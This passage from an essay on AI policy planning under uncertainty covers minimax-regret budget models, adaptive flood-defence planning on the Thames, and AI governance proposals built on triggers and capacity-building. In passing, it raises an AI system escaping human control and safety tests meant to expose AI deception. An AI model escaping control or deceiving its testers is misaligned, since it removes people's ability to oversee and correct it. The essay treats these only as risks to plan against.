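The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which rises from 1 − *d* to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. The second is how good the future will be if people avoid catastrophe, which falls from 1 to 1 − *c*. The table gives the results for *c* = 0.5.

| Future | Value | Best share | Best value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (*d* = 0) | 1 − 0.5*x* | 0 | 1 | 0.5*x* |
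| Most likely (*d* = 0.5) | 0.5 + 0.25*x* − 0.25*x*² | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25(*x* − 0.5)² |
| Worst (*d* = 1) | *x* − 0.5*x*² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5(1 − *x*)² |

A two-case planner considers only the last two rows. Between *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 1, regret rises in the most likely future and falls in the worst one, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

0.25(*x* − 0.5)² = 0.5(1 − *x*)².

Taking square roots gives *x* − 0.5 = √2(1 − *x*), so *x* = (0.5 + √2)/(1 + √2), or about 0.79. The foundation would spend about 79% of its budget on cutting risk.

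Once the benign future is on the list, that share has a regret of about 0.40 there, far above its regret of 0.02 in the other two. The foundation now has to balance the benign future against the worst one:

0.5*x* = 0.5(1 − *x*)².

This simplifies to *x*² − 3*x* + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. Adding one good future therefore cuts the share spent on risk by more than half.

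The new share is not obviously better. It lowers regret in the benign future from 0.40 to 0.19 but raises it in the worst future from 0.02 to 0.19. In the worst future, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 79% to 38%. Many AI safety researchers would find that unacceptable, and they could reasonably object that *c* = 0.5 gives far too much weight to improving outcomes.

| Value lost if nothing goes to improving outcomes (*c*) | Share spent on risk, benign future left out | Share spent on risk, all three futures |
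|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 38% |

At *c* = 0.1, spending everything on risk is best in both the most likely and the worst futures, so a planner who considers only those two faces no trade-off. Regret is 0.1*x* in the benign future and 0.9 − *x* + 0.1*x*² in the worst. These are equal when *x*² − 11*x* + 9 = 0, so *x* is about 0.89. Leaving out the benign future therefore changes the share spent on risk by only 11 percentage points.

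There is good reason to doubt the last row. With *c* = 0.5, a planner maximising expected value would spend nothing on preventing catastrophe unless its average probability was above one in three, and hardly anyone who works on AI safety would accept that. Forethought believes that even a future without catastrophe will probably fall far short of the best one. That could support a high *c*, but only if the foundation's money can reduce the shortfall.

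### Why testing more futures doesn't help here

RDM analysts would normally test thousands of values of *d* instead of three. In this model, the extra values would change nothing as long as the list already included 0 and 1. The table shows the regret of the two shares at five levels of difficulty, with *c* = 0.5.

| Difficulty (*d*) | Regret when 79% goes to risk | Regret when 38% goes to risk |
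|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.191 |
| 0.25 | 0.178 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.191 |

For any fixed share, plotting value against *d* gives a straight line. The best attainable value at each *d* is the highest of these lines across all possible shares, so it traces a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. Regret is this curve minus the line for the chosen share, so it is convex too. A convex curve between two endpoints reaches its maximum at one of them, so the largest regret occurs at *d* = 0 or *d* = 1.

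The minimax-regret answer therefore depends only on the best and worst cases, not the most likely one. A foundation that could examine only two futures could find that answer from those two, but two-case planning replaces one of them with a future that doesn't affect the answer. By contrast, a foundation maximising expected value needs only the average difficulty, because value is linear in *d*. If that average were 0.5, it would spend half its budget on risk, however widely its estimates varied.

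The extreme futures determine the choice only because, in the model, risk is easiest to reduce where it is greatest. If catastrophe were certain in the worst future regardless of spending, every share would have zero regret there. The benign and most likely futures would then determine the choice, and the share spent on risk would fall to about 9%. If the chance of success followed an S-shaped curve, so that extra work achieved most in intermediate futures, the largest regret could also fall there. A real analysis would still have to test intermediate futures, because nobody would know the curve's shape in advance.

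### What does the money buy?

The invented model assumes that the foundation could remove all the risk by spending its whole budget on it. No foundation could do that. Suppose instead that the whole budget would remove only a small share *e* of the risk in the worst future, and that *c* is small too. Regret is then roughly *e*(1 − *x*) in the worst future and *cx* in the benign one. Setting them equal gives

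*x* ≈ *e* / (*e* + *c*).

If *e* is 10% and *c* is 5%, about two-thirds of the budget should go to risk. If *c* is only 1%, about 91% should. A planner who left out the benign future would spend everything on risk in both cases. The foundation therefore needs to know how *e* compares with *c* more than the exact value of either.

Neither number is known even roughly. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. The paper considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. To keep both promises, safety research must make the most advanced system about 57 times less dangerous within 30 months. If the research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company doing nothing else would need at least 17.2 of those months. If it is half as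 productive, no policy can keep both promises.

Preparing for unproductive research is also expensive. In Gan's model, one policy that fulfils both promises even if research is unproductive costs customers 13% of the value of five years of services. If the regulator could rely on the assumed productivity, the cheapest policy of the same general type would cost 4.1%. This is one of the few estimates of the cost of preparing for a bad case in AI, but it depends on the same unmeasured judgements as the rest of the model.

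*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) points out that exploratory modeling doesn't require one correct model, so analysts don't have to agree on a model to calculate regret. They do need some models to start from, as climate researchers had for *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. AI researchers have published models of how fast AI will advance, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent analysts stress-test the influential ones. But these models don't estimate what a grant for retraining workers or writing technical standards would achieve.

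### Who decides how good or bad the extremes can be?

If only the best and worst futures in the range matter, people will argue about which futures those should be. The table shows the share spent on risk under minimax regret for different choices of the two, using the invented model with *c* = 0.5.

| | Worst future *d* = 0.8 | Worst future *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best future *d* = 0 | 28% | 38% |
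| Best future *d* = 0.2 | 39% | 50% |

Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous even in the best case can raise the share from 38% to 50% by moving one end of the range. Someone who thinks guaranteed catastrophe is too extreme to consider can lower it to 28%. The foundation's staff would still have to agree on which futures are too unlikely to include.

They would also have to put a value on extinction. In the model, extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1. If a trustee thinks extinction is as bad as the best future is good, extinction is worth −1. The gap between the two doubles, so the loss from neglecting outcomes is half as large relative to that gap. This has the same effect as lowering *c* from 0.5 to 0.25, and the share spent on risk rises from 38% to 70%. If extinction is worth −9, the share rises to 95%.

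Gan notes that measuring regret on a different scale could change how the divisions in the computing study rank when catastrophe is very likely. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, for instance, the division chosen in the study lowers the risk of catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%. That is only about one percentage point, but it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.2%.

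### When other people react

The invented model also treats the problem's difficulty as fixed, whatever the foundation spends. That works for rainfall, which a new reservoir doesn't change, but AI companies and governments respond to one another. Gan represents a rival only by the one-year limit on delay, and doesn't model what the rival would do.

Other models suggest that these reactions could cancel some of the benefit of safety spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on another company's AI model invest less in safety as that company invests more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which a regulator sets minimum safety standards, one company develops a general system, and specialists then adapt it. As the title indicates, standards that are too weak can do harm. Mengesha cites climate experiments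 in which people stopped contributing to a shared defence when they didn't know where the danger threshold lay, even though they wanted to cooperate.

Suppose other developers cancelled half the effect of the foundation's spending on risk by doing less themselves. With *c* = 0.5 and all three futures on the list, the share spent on risk would fall from 38% to about 27%. If other developers followed the foundation's example instead, the share could rise. Misjudging their reaction could therefore change the budget as much as misjudging the range of difficulty.

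Regulators may not need to predict some of these reactions. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) derives a limit on the pace of development that works even if the regulator doesn't know the firm's preferences or how the firm learns about danger. The limit changes as people learn more, whereas the foundation in the invented model divides its money only once.

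## Can plans that adapt avoid a choice between good and bad futures?

The foundation in the invented model had to divide its whole budget before it knew how difficult the problem was. A real funder can spend some money now and decide how to spend the rest after seeing what happens. If waiting had no downside and the evidence always arrived in time, the funder would never have to choose between preparing for good futures and bad ones.

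### How an adaptive plan works

Planners call one version of this approach dynamic adaptive policy pathways. They choose near-term actions and work out the conditions in which each would stop being good enough. They then map the alternatives they could switch to, producing several possible sequences of actions, or pathways. To know when to switch, they choose measurements to watch, called signposts. For each signpost they set a trigger, the value at which they will start preparing the next action.

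The trigger has to come well before the current action fails. Suppose a town will need a higher sea wall once the sea has risen by 30 cm, and the wall takes ten years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, the town has to start when the rise reaches 20 cm. If the rate might increase to 1.5 cm a year, it should start at 15 cm.

The adaptive plans for Schiphol airport and the Colorado River used triggers of this kind in simulations. London has had such a plan for its real flood defences since 2012.

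### The Thames Estuary plan

Nine major barriers and about 330 kilometres of walls and embankments protect 1.42 million people around the Thames from tidal flooding. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, officials check every five years how the estuary is changing and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and public attitudes to flooding.

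The clearest trigger concerns how often the agency closes the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London. The agency closes the gates when a tide would otherwise spill over the walls upstream. It wants to average no more than 50 closures a year, because frequent closures disrupt shipping and leave too little time for maintenance. As the sea rises, it plans to stay within that limit by raising some upstream walls by about 50 cm, so that the Barrier can stay open during higher tides.

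Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that closures passed 50 for the first time in the winter of 2013–14, and that London's mayor called for a review of the city's flood plans. But the limit applies to the average, and one wet winter may be a fluke. Averaging prevents false alarms but delays real ones. If closures jumped permanently from 20 a year to 60, a ten-year average would not pass 50 until the eighth year.

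*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a paper on the design of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, says a review can lead officials either to keep the chosen option and change its timing or to switch to another option. The Environment Agency keeps the required height of each wall fixed and changes only the date. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what changed in the first full review.

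| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what to do about the Barrier itself | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

Brand and Haigh attribute the change from 2065 to 2050 partly to a new tool for forecasting closures, which accounts for tidal cycles lasting several years.

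The plan can also take advantage of a good future, because the agency can postpone the work if the sea rises more slowly than expected. Postponing a £20 billion barrier by ten years would be worth about £5 billion at a discount rate of 3% a year. The plan is still cautious, because the agency based its ten-year review on the highest rate of sea-level rise in the latest UK projections. But only the dates of the work depend on that rate. If it is too high, the agency would schedule the right walls too early, and it would have several chances to correct the dates before building them.

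Keeping options open takes resources. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, from upgrading the Barrier to building a new one with locks further downstream. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for all of them, in an estuary where demand for land is very high.

The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a Financial Times report in August that officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build. If it took that long, a decision by the plan's 2040 deadline would have the new barrier ready by 2070. To have it ready by 2060, the decision would be needed by 2030, and to have it ready by 2050, the decision would have been needed by 2020. According to the report, closures were also expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, up to 15 years before the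 deadline for raising the upstream walls.

London may still have enough time, since thirty years is the longest estimate and 2050 the earliest date. But the sea rises slowly, scientists have measured it for over a century, and the agency has a plan designed for this problem. If the signal can come too late even under those conditions, AI planners should expect theirs to come too late as well.

Good monitoring also doesn't pay for construction. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* reports that the plan's own advisers wrote to the responsible minister to ask for long-term funding and for legal force in local planning. An adaptive plan therefore relies on competent institutions, which are part of what makes a world benign.

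### Preparing to regulate AI

The best-developed adaptive strategy for AI comes from two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building up their ability to regulate it well later. The essay rests on four assumptions:

- Developers may well build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
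- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to respond.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

A web version of Winter and Bullock's essay adds a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments adopt sensible measures.

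A government would have good reason to hire experts even if it ignored the fifth assumption. The assumption matters much more for the advice to hold back on strict rules in the meantime, which is attractive only if the rules would probably do more harm than they prevented. According to the four-assumption version, there is no scientifically certain way to tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so it relies on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Although the strategy prepares for bad futures, it still depends, for now, on the future being fairly good.

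Most of the measures would give governments better information or more skilled staff. Developers would report on their most advanced systems and publish their safety policies, and the law would protect employees who warned the authorities of serious dangers. Governments would test AI systems, set security standards to prevent them from being stolen, and pay enough to recruit experts. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, though Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

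Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost companies almost nothing. They estimate that one abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that even a 5% chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would justify the expense. Like other arguments from enormous stakes, this one could justify almost anything, so a government still has to decide which measures most deserve its limited staff and political capital. Winter and Bullock accept that most of the measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled permanently.

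### Does the strategy suit industry too well?

Some people suspect that the strategy is convenient for AI companies. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Bullock, discusses this concern. The companies do seem comfortable with parts of the strategy. They did not object to the basic idea of the abandoned reporting rule, and some have asked for mandatory audits.

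Industry support doesn't make a policy bad. Bullock (2026) suggests that companies might prefer competent, targeted regulation if the public suddenly demanded action. The danger is that governments will adopt only half of the strategy, avoiding regulation without building capacity. Avoiding regulation takes no effort, while building capacity needs money and legislation every year. A government that didn't build capacity would have the same policy as one that had decided to leave AI to the market.

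Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should support building capacity while they campaign for those rules, because measures such as a ban on new data centres have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This is good advice as long as the two campaigns don't compete for the same political attention.

### Could governments miss the moment to act?

Winter and Bullock warn that governments which wait for unmistakable evidence before building capacity will probably be too late. Governments that have built the capacity could also wait too long to use it. Even a well-informed US government could fail to act, since only 27 bills became law in 2023. A reader commenting on Bullock's article thought that deciding when to use the capacity was harder than building it.

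One remedy is for legislators to write an if-then rule in advance that takes effect only when some condition is met. But the condition can go out of date. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model based on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law but gives more power to unelected officials.

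They stop short of recommending broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. Leaving out these powers makes abuse less likely but could slow the response if an AI system escaped human control. Even planners who want to keep their options open therefore have to decide which of these bad futures to guard against more.

### Triggers that start a review

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to separate policies that are useful in every scenario, such as building government expertise and the ability to test AI systems, from those that depend on when powerful AI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Planners should state their assumptions about timing and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

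The evidence depends on the policy.

| Policy | What should prompt a change |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | Abilities that AI systems show in tests, before their release |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Nothing, because support should be continuous |
| Help for workers | Job losses, wages and productivity |

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for reassessing long timelines. One is AI completing several-week software projects without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

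But they caution against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams, mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and gained users very quickly. Policy did not change dramatically after any one of these. Planners struggle to specify the right threshold in advance, people dispute its importance when AI crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

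Sarma and colleagues therefore want regular reassessments informed by indicators, much like those in the Thames plan. This is sensible for most policies, but a review can easily end with no decision. Planners could reduce that risk by naming in advance who will conduct the review and when that person must publish a decision.

### When waiting for a signal fails

Some of the most important signals are inside AI companies. The share of AI research that AI systems do is probably the best early sign of a sudden acceleration, but companies may not want to reveal it to competitors or regulators. Sarma and colleagues consider outside estimates far less reliable.

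A clear public signal is still useless if events move faster than the response. If a regulator needs 18 months to act on a warning and the danger arrives in 12, better monitoring won't help. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

Some steps also remove the chance to adapt. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back. Laws can be nearly as hard to reverse. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock had opposed the ban partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or replace the state laws with federal ones.

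Finally, keeping an option open can cost more than the option is worth. Suppose a project costs 10 and returns 30 if the world turns out to be benign and the project is ready. Of the 10, 1 pays for preparation, such as drafting a law, that lets the foundation finish the project quickly later. The table shows the net value of three approaches.

| | Benign world, early signal | Benign world, late signal | No benign world | Largest regret |
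|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 20 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| Prepare now, finish after the signal | 20 | 20 | −1 | 1 |
| Wait for the signal | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Preparing is clearly the best choice under minimax regret. Melbourne might have done something similar by building its desalination plant in stages. But suppose the foundation prepared 25 such projects, each for a different benign world, and only one of those worlds could arrive. It would spend 25 on preparation and 9 on finishing the right project, and get back 30. It would lose 4 even though a benign world had arrived, so it has to choose which options to keep.

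### Which projects for benign worlds can wait?

Most of the projects that would do the most good in benign worlds have some parts that can wait and others that can't. The division below between the two is a judgement.

| Project | Can wait for a signal | Has to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the economic gains from AI | Payments | Tax law and a system for making payments |
| Tools for public reasoning | Widespread use | Trials, and access to public records |
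| Research on good long-run outcomes | Most of it | Work on decisions that will be hard to reverse |
| Training researchers | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Building institutions | Strong legal powers | Hiring, and practice in testing AI systems |
| Retraining workers | Most courses | Funding and the capacity to run courses |
| Technical standards | Making them compulsory | Developing the tests |
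| International forums | Treaties | Personal contacts and ways to verify compliance |
| Resilience | Defences against specific new threats | General defences, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks |

Sarma and colleagues say that help for workers, such as retraining, can respond to actual job losses, but that governments need years to pass the laws and set up the programmes behind it. They also warn that if AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, there might be too few comparable jobs to retrain people for. Early funding should therefore go to systems that could provide unemployment benefits as well as retraining, which would be useful whether or not new jobs appeared.

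Good news about AI is also harder to recognise than bad news. A serious accident is easy to notice, but a year without one could mean that alignment is easy, that developers were lucky, or that a problem is still hidden. Forecast dates are also poor triggers for changing a plan, because they have moved by many years in a short time. A funder who waits for proof that the world is benign may miss the opportunity.

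Planners could at least write triggers for good news. Both examples from Sarma and colleagues would show AI advancing faster than expected, although the same measurements could also reveal a slowdown. A foundation might, for instance, plan to move part of its emergency reserve into training researchers and building institutions if the share of AI research done by AI stayed flat for two years. It could also plan to move some alignment money into preventing misuse and sharing the economic gains if the same safety methods kept working on several generations of more capable systems, including in tests designed to expose deception.
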